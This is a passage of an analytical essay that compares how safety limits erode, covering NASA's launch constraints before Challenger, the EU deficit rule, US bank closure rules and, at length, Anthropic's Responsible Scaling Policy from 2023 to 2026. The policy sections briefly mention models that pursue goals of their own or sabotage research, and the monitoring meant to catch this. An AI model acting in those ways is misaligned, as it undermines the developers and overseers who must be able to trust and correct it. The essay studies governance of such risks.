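Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule, as the commission's report suggested. By her account, the purpose of a launch constraint at NASA was to ensure that a problem got an extra review, "not to halt flight". A waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception once the review was complete. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. If the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people inside an organisation come to accept as normal what outsiders would see as a departure from its standards.

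If she is right, the launch constraint was a warning indicator despite its name. Mulloy's testimony supports her. He told the commission that a constraint required him to present data showing that the latest damage was within NASA's experience. Marshall's written definition was stricter, requiring a reason to think the problem would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy believed he had one, because he blamed the April failure on a leak check done at too low a pressure to reveal a bad ring, and Marshall had since raised the pressure. Russell, at Thiokol, understood a constraint to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed that the problem was under control.

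Vaughan's defence of the managers is weaker in places than she suggests. According to the commission, the failure to report the constraint upwards did break a NASA requirement. She also faults the commission for its treatment of Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer who wrote in 1977 that making "no change" to the joint was unacceptable, a milder claim than that the design itself was unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the joint's history reports his words accurately, and it identifies Ray as the real author of a 1979 memo that called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable".

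Robert Allinson, who writes on management ethics, attacked Vaughan's conclusion that the disaster was a mistake. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) argues that calling it a mistake hides the choices people made, such as buying the booster from the bidder whose design had ranked last of four on engineering. He repeats an argument by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission. If engineers design a bridge beam not to crack, and a crack then runs a third of the way through it, the design has failed, and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, is gentler and finds most of Vaughan's case persuasive, but objects that her insistence that people followed the rules "tends to assume what needs to be proven". He adds that she had limited access to events inside Thiokol, where engineers may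 have been more worried than the documents suggest.

These critics disagree with Vaughan mainly about blame. She and the commission give similar accounts of how the limit weakened, in which each safe landing made the next exception easier to defend. Feynman called this "a kind of Russian roulette". In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam insulation damaged its wing during launch. The investigators' findings echoed those on Challenger, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

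### The 3 percent deficit limit

Countries in the European Union are supposed to keep their annual government deficits within 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). The limit matters most in the euro area, where heavy borrowing by one government can create costs for the others. In the early 2000s, governments reported their own figures and the European Commission, the EU's executive, assessed them. The Council, where national finance ministers meet, decided what to do about a breach.

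The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 put deadlines on this procedure, which *Commission v Council* (European Court of Justice, 2004) sets out. Once the Council had found an excessive deficit, it recommended corrections and gave the government at most four months to act. If the government did too little, the Council could give it formal notice and eventually fine it. If a country kept failing to comply, the regulation said that the Council "shall impose sanctions" within ten months of the date the country reported its figures. But every step needed a two-thirds majority of the weighted votes, and nobody could force ministers to vote for it.

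In 2003 the Council found excessive deficits in Germany and then in France. That autumn the Commission judged that neither had done enough and asked the Council to give both notice. France would have had to cut its deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, by 1 percent of GDP in 2004, and Germany by 0.8 percent. Both economies were close to stagnation, so the cuts would have been painful. On 25 November the proposals failed to win the necessary majorities. The rules kept each country out of the votes on its own case but let it vote on the other's. The ministers then agreed to hold both procedures "in abeyance for the time being" and welcomed promises to bring the deficits below 3 percent by 2005.

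The Commission had also proposed 2005, although France's original deadline was 2004. The two sides therefore agreed on the new date but disagreed on what should happen if the governments missed it. After a formal notice, the next step would have been sanctions, whereas after a broken promise the ministers would only have returned to the question of whether to give notice.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the court upheld part of its case. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), explains that the ministers could suspend a procedure only in the circumstances listed in the regulation, and could not rewrite their recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. The court annulled the November conclusions on those grounds. It refused to annul the failed votes, because a proposal that falls short of a majority produces no decision to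 challenge. The procedure could therefore stall simply because the ministers did not agree.

The economist Daniel Gros told the broadcaster VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines. The day after the ruling, the Commission decided to make no new recommendations on the two countries until the autumn, as King (2004) reported in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*. Germany missed the 2005 deadline. The Council closed both cases in 2007 without fining either country.

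By then governments had changed the rules. According to a summary by Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, the 2005 reform let the Council consider "other relevant factors" if a deficit stayed close to 3 percent and the excess was temporary. It also extended the deadlines and redefined a severe economic downturn. In return, governments with excessive deficits were asked to improve their underlying budgets by at least 0.5 percent of GDP a year. Much of this made economic sense, because a government that cuts spending in a slump can make the slump worse. But France and Germany helped to write the new rules soon after breaking the old ones. The limit stayed at 3 percent, but part of the rule had become what lawyers call a standard, because the consequences of exceeding the limit now depended on what the Council considered relevant, close and temporary.

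A 2011 reform made it harder for ministers to protect one another's countries from sanctions. A fine that the Commission recommends against a euro-area country for failing to correct its deficit now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it. But the Commission can still decide not to punish. In 2016, after the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers accepted.

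The rules in force since April 2024 keep the 3 percent limit. Each government now also agrees a multi-year spending path, and the EU judges it mainly by whether it keeps to that path. A country with an excessive deficit must normally still improve its underlying budget by at least 0.5 percent of GDP a year. Fines are now smaller, at up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months, in the hope that the EU will be more willing to impose them. A government can depart from its path in exceptional circumstances if the Council approves, and from 2025 many did so to spend more on defence.

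The harm done by the leniency of 2003 is hard to judge. No disaster followed directly from the French and German deficits. The debt crisis that began in 2009 started in Greece, which had reported false figures, and tougher treatment of France and Germany might not have prevented it. The leniency more clearly damaged the pact's credibility, since smaller countries had seen that the largest ones could exceed the limit without paying a fine.

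### Closing failing banks

The US government insures bank deposits, so it bears the loss when a failed bank's assets do not cover its deposits. In the 1980s regulators often let weak banks stay open in the hope that the banks would recover. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that in about half the cases regulators had neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally. This is time inconsistency again, because a regulator who has promised to close weak banks will usually find a reason to delay when a particular bank is failing.

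Later that year Congress took away much of the discretion by creating a system called prompt corrective action, which tightens restrictions on a bank as its capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors. The table shows a simplified version with one of the ratios that regulators use. Banks must also meet others that account for how risky their assets are.

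| Tier | Capital as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must also take stronger steps, such as making it raise capital or replace managers |
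| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, counting only tangible equity | Regulators must normally close it within 90 days |

Tangible equity leaves out assets such as goodwill, which are worth little once a bank fails. Banks calculate their own capital every quarter, and examiners check the figures.

The closure rule has a narrow exception. A regulator that wants to try something else must explain in writing why this would work better, and must get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund and would pay for the delay. The permission lasts up to 90 days at a time. After about a year, the regulator must close a bank that is still critically undercapitalised, unless the bank is solvent and improving and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

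The financial crisis tested the system severely. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), more than 300 insured institutions had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that regulators had implemented prompt corrective action appropriately (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011), so they had not gone back to their habits of the 1980s. The inspector general attributed the system's limited effect to its reliance on capital and to how suddenly the economy had declined.

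The auditors reached a similar conclusion about bank capital, according to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*. They found that capital lags behind other signs of a bank's health, and that a system that relied on it did little to save troubled banks or contain the cost of their failures.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of loans, $920 million of insured deposits and $80 million of capital. Property prices fall, and the bank will eventually lose $120 million on its loans, but it records the losses only as borrowers fall behind. After it has recorded $40 million, its capital is still about 4.2 percent of its assets, and it counts as adequately capitalised. When recorded losses reach $62 million, capital drops to 1.9 percent, and regulators close the bank that same day without granting a waiver. But the loans are worth only $880 million,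 so the insurance fund still loses $40 million.

An earlier trigger would have to use a measure that changes sooner than capital, such as the number of borrowers who have stopped paying. Economist Paul Kupiec's *Fixing prompt corrective action* (2016) recommends a ratio based on nonperforming assets as an early warning. Regulators could then restrict a bank's lending while it still had capital to lose, though they would also restrict some banks that would have recovered. The auditors' criticism that capital falls too late to serve as a warning does not justify letting banks hold less of it, although bankers welcomed the criticism as support for their complaint that regulators cared too much about capital.

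In December 2011 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, sent Congress a report on possible changes (CLMR, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action*, 2011). Regulators later raised several of the capital requirements, but the tiers still depend on capital. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised in its last regular report before it collapsed in March 2023, although rising interest rates had already caused unrealised losses on its bonds about as large as its equity.

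Prompt corrective action may still have helped. Losses might have been larger if regulators had kept the discretion they had in the 1980s, and some banks probably raised capital early to stay out of the lower tiers.

NASA's constraint failed because Mulloy, the manager who had to get the boosters ready for launch, could also waive it. The deficit limit failed because finance ministers had to agree to punish their own colleagues. The bank rule worked better, since any delay needed the consent of the agency that would pay for it, but it depended on a measurement that changed too late. An AI developer that tests its own models and grants its own exceptions is in much the same position as Mulloy was in 1985. Giving an outside body control over the exceptions would address that weakness, but the body could still act too late if the tests detected a dangerous ability only after the model was in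 use.

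## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework from any developer. In version 1.0, the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its scaling, meaning its progress towards larger and more capable models, "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for those models. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. It removed the promise in February 2026, and that November it delayed its next model although no rule required it to.

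| Version | In force from | Main change to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Pause kept, but self-replication now leads only to more testing, and tests are no longer fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause removed, regular risk reports added |
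| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded, freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More say for the company's trustees over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new kinds of weapon reworded |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again |

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic grouped its safety procedures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2, the set for the models of 2023, included training models to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divides ASL-3 into two standards. The deployment standard requires the company to show that people trying to misuse the model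 are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently. The security standard requires it to protect the model's weights against most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies.

Anthropic left ASL-4 and everything above it largely undefined because it could not yet tell which safeguards a model several generations away would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), summarises the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. At the higher levels, Anthropic had therefore promised to pause at thresholds it had not yet defined. It had also committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it had a model at the level below, so that it would set each threshold before reaching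 it.

Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had intended the levels as a "forcing function", so that staff would work harder on safeguards because a launch depended on them. The company also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that each threshold would be an occasion to press governments to act. It recognised from the start that it probably could not provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those levels were reached.

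### What changed before 2026

Version 2.0 retained what Anthropic called its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Most of the changes concerned how the company would find out whether a model needed those safeguards.

Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically needed stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that leads to further tests and faster preparation of safeguards, so Anthropic had turned part of a stop condition into a warning indicator. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought those abilities called for ASL-3. It may well be right, and nobody has to keep a threshold that was only a first guess, but the company was judging its own limit and had not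 said in 2023 what evidence would change its mind.

Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance. It would have to show, using whatever tests seemed best at the time, that a model was far enough below each threshold. This is stricter because the company bears the burden of proof, though it can also choose its evidence after seeing the model, which loosens the requirement. Version 1.0 had also required a sixfold safety margin between the model under test and the danger level. The margin was measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Version 2.0 replaced it with informal forecasts because Anthropic did not think the science of testing could support an exact figure.

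When Anthropic published version 2.0, it disclosed several occasions on which it had fallen short of version 1.0, and it keeps the list on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and few firms would have volunteered such small lapses. It changed the rules as well as its own practice, extending the deadline to six months and removing the sixfold margin. One of the two lessons it drew was that the policy needed "more flexibility".

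Version 2.1 split the threshold for AI research in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The upper threshold, AI R&D-5, applied to a model that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in the pace at which models improve. It required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to withstand attempted theft by hostile states. In the same version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels.

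### The pause clause and the insider footnote

By version 2.2 the promise to pause had become a sequence of steps. If Anthropic could not immediately provide the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. Meanwhile, it would compare every model in training with the one that needed better security. If a new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until the security standard was in place.

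This commitment was narrower than most people remembered. A footnote allowed Anthropic to continue training a model once it met the security standard, even if it did not yet know how to release the model safely. The company also expected that the stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", since interim measures were available. Two executives decided whether those measures were adequate. They had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, but did not need the consent of either.

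Version 2.2 differed from its predecessor mainly in one footnote about insiders. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only employees who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a foreign state. From 14 May 2025 it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. This definition depends on access and has little to do with skill, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

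Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

Anthropic justified the footnote by arguing that the main weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak that worked on every topic than from a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk, and that the danger at the lower AI research threshold was sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not involve stolen weights. These are reasonable arguments, though a single thief could publish the weights, giving everyone an unguarded model. The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic had written the standard long before it had to meet it, but narrowed it in the last days before then. Outsiders can't tell whether the company could have met the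 old standard in May 2025. If it couldn't, the amendment spared it from having to delay the launch or find interim measures. If it could, it gave up some protection for little benefit.

### Acting on a "cannot rule out" finding

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model was unable to help a novice make a weapon, although it had not shown that the model could. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company had committed to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not demonstrate that the model was far enough below it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could neither demonstrate that models were close to the threshold nor rule out the danger.

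This rule solves part of the measurement problem because a company that must add safeguards unless it can prove a model is safe has a reason to test well. Good tests are its only way to avoid the extra safeguards. If it had to act only on proof of danger, it would have a reason to test lazily, because weak tests rarely prove anything. For Opus 4, the rule mainly required extra security and a set of classifiers, smaller models that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had these safeguards ready, so it did not have to pause. It later judged that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, and credited the policy with making it develop better classifiers.

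The activation is the best evidence that the original design could work. It is weaker evidence about the promise to pause, because Anthropic never had to choose between the safeguards and the launch. The promise may have led the company to get the classifiers ready, as intended, but Anthropic also had commercial and legal reasons to keep its model from helping with bioweapons.

By early 2026, Claude models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the results still could not establish whether the risk was low or high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more capable models are available before they finish.

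### Judging AI research by opinion

The threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, was harder to rule out. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule it out if a model was unable to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because such a model could not replace a researcher. This test is useful only while models fail it, and by February 2026 Anthropic was relying on judgement. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

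Anthropic's reason for not applying the "cannot rule out" rule, which a strict reader of the policy might question, was partly practical. A few months earlier, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The report contained much of the same material as the written case that AI R&D-4 called for. Anthropic therefore did much of what the threshold required while maintaining that the model had not reached it.

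Outside testers had similar difficulties. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, a judgment based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, all provided by Anthropic. It also ran a few tests during ten working days of access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with Mythos 5.1, describes METR's findings as consistent with the company's view that the model was "well below" its human researchers.

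These judgements may still be right, since people who work with a model every day may know more about its weaknesses than any benchmark can reveal. But an interview has no score, which leaves the company more room to judge its own model leniently. METR's outside check was also less independent than it looked, because much of its evidence came from Anthropic.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company hopes to get the industry recommendations adopted through example, research and lobbying, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table gives the four thresholds in simplified form.

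| If AI systems can... | Anthropic plans to... | It recommends that every leading developer... |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply similar protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by some states |
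| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Publish its assessment of the systems, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour and seek external review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

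As the models become more dangerous, Anthropic's own commitments become weaker relative to what it thinks safety requires, so the gap between the second and third columns grows from row to row. In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, but in the last it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that advanced.

Anthropic replaced the pause mostly with disclosure requirements. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its public models, and on internal models that pose significant extra risk. In the report, it must describe what the models can do, how the safeguards work and how much risk remains, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also state whether it believes it has crossed any of the four thresholds and whether it meets its own industry recommendations. The chief executive and the Responsible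 Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that depend on it. They need the consent of the board and the trust only if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the extra risk from Anthropic's models small.

A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, safeguards, model behaviour and public policy. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress publicly. It will "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it has failed to reach them. By April 2026 it had achieved two of the first goals, neither of which set conditions for stopping any activity: launching several unconventional security research projects and completing an internal report on how long to keep users' data.

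External review is the closest the policy comes to an outside check, though reviewers cannot delay a model. Anthropic must have at least one independent expert organisation examine a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that has crossed the AI research threshold) and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see an almost complete text, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can disagree with the company in public, including about what it removed.

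### When Anthropic would still have to stop

The word "delay" survives in Appendix A of version 3.0, which lists commitments that depend on competitors. The appendix has three scenarios.

In the first case, Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop another. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

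The second scenario applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match their precautions, and delay until it has done so. The third applies if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

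The appendix requires Anthropic to pause when it has a clear lead, and so would be least disadvantaged by pausing, or when every other developer is already being careful. Suppose instead that Anthropic and two rivals are within four months of each other, and one rival takes few precautions. Neither of the first two scenarios then applies. The third may require Anthropic to improve a safeguard, but nothing requires it to stop, however dangerous its own model is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described roughly this state of the industry in November 2026, when he wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

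### The reasons for dropping the promise

Anthropic presented the change as the answer to a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

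Anthropic contrasted the new approach with the old policy's promise to keep risk acceptable whatever other developers did. This slightly overstates the old promise. A footnote in the version 2 policies had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. That clause was an exception to the rule, whereas the rule in version 3.0 applies only if certain conditions about competitors are met.

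The company gave three more specific reasons. First, capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, so reaching one did not persuade anybody else to act. Second, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a study by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

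The first reason only weakly supports the deletion. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to assume the worst when results were ambiguous, and Anthropic had done so with Opus 4. Ambiguity weakened the company's case for action by others but did not prevent the company from acting.

The third reason is much stronger, because if no company can protect its weights from a determined state, a promise to do so before training the next model amounts to a promise to stop training indefinitely. Anthropic considered keeping the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Openly repealing the promise is better than diluting it this way or, as the euro area's finance ministers did in 2003, keeping a limit on paper without enforcing it.

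But Anthropic had expected in 2023 that it might be unable to protect the most capable models on its own. A stop condition is most useful in that situation, when a developer can build a model that it cannot make safe. The timing fits Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency. The promise had already benefited Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic then repealed it "before we reach these higher levels", and so before its most demanding part applied. Rivals, staff and lawmakers who had relied on the promise had no say in the decision. Under both the old and new policies, Anthropic's board can change the text after consulting the trustees.

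Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputes the collective action argument's assumption that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", meaning that its good practices spread to competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company that races to build superintelligence in order to set an example also leads others to race. If even Anthropic's precautions are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, its example does not make up for the racing that it encourages. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not.

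The strength of the case for deleting the commitment depends heavily on what a pause by Anthropic would have achieved. If rivals had taken its customers and continued development, the company is right that a pause could have made things worse. But a pause might have done a great deal of good if it had alarmed governments or given cautious people at other companies an argument for stopping. Nobody knows which would have happened, because no leading developer had tried a long pause.

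### Crossing the AI research threshold

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in less than five months. One amendment let the trustees demand an external review from April and required them to approve the reviewers. Another, in May, rewrote the threshold for new kinds of weapon. A model now reaches it if it can replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold is clearer than the old one, "significantly help", and probably harder to reach.

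The threshold for AI research changed twice. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer either to researchers' productivity or to the models' progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is more demanding because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

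Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts the threshold as met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects progress at double the previous rate and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. For example, if the company's computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

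In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only made up for a decline in other sources of progress. For example, if the pace would fall by half without AI tools and the tools double it again, AI is responsible for half of all progress, but the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic saw no strong reason in such a case to expect the pace to keep rising. The company acknowledged that the threshold, which is supposed to identify the start of rapid self-improvement by AI, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

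Anthropic made these revisions public and marked the differences, so critics could follow them. But it was redefining the threshold while approaching it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins by listing changes to the policy since the previous report, including two new thresholds.

The commentator Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of the August report put the acceleration of Anthropic's research at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's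 Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such measurement. In its wider study of the company that autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3. Under the 2025 "cannot rule out" rule, an estimate just below the threshold with a range that wide would have counted as crossing it. Version 3.4 has no such rule for this threshold, so the company could publish the more favorable reading, that the threshold had not been crossed.

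The public also had to take much of METR's verdict on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up, which is a real danger. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders therefore had a good deal more information than in 2023, when nobody outside the company wrote a public review of its risk assessments.

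On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this finding on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company is heading. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz was more critical, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the system card, he titled the section on this risk "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

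Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, it made external review compulsory for heavily redacted Risk Reports and brought the company within the scope of Appendix A, whose duties to delay depend on what competitors are doing. METR calls the line an "early warning threshold", which fairly describes what it had become. The nearest equivalent in version 2.2 was AI R&D-5. Anthropic had committed to specifying the safeguards for that threshold before training or releasing any model that reached it, and had said that they would include, at a minimum, security against theft by states.

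### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model. The LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so it moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay was mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

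He also disclosed two restrictions on models the company had already trained. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. The company had also limited its employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The delay to pretraining could last longer than six weeks if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

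These steps resemble what the old policy might have required. Anthropic had found that its models were about to become much more capable, judged its security inadequate and held back the next model. Competitors were close behind, and version 3.0 had described a unilateral pause in that situation as potentially harmful. Evidently the company does not think that every pause gives control to less careful developers, and it considers a six-week delay acceptable. Anyone who predicted in February that Anthropic would never again pause voluntarily was wrong.

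People on LessWrong disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up by delaying. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether it might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. RogerDearnaley answered that the company was taking other expensive steps too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These moves are harder to explain as part of a normal pause between training runs. Jacob Young thought employees would expose the pause if it were a sham. Anthropic had also given METR and two other organisations access to its models similar to that of employees, so outsiders may be able to check at least part of the account.

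Anthropic's share price provides a little evidence about the financial cost of the delay. The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much damage, but rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating, and a single day's trading can't separate the two effects. Even if investors reward a short delay, that tells us little about whether the company would accept a long one that frightened them.

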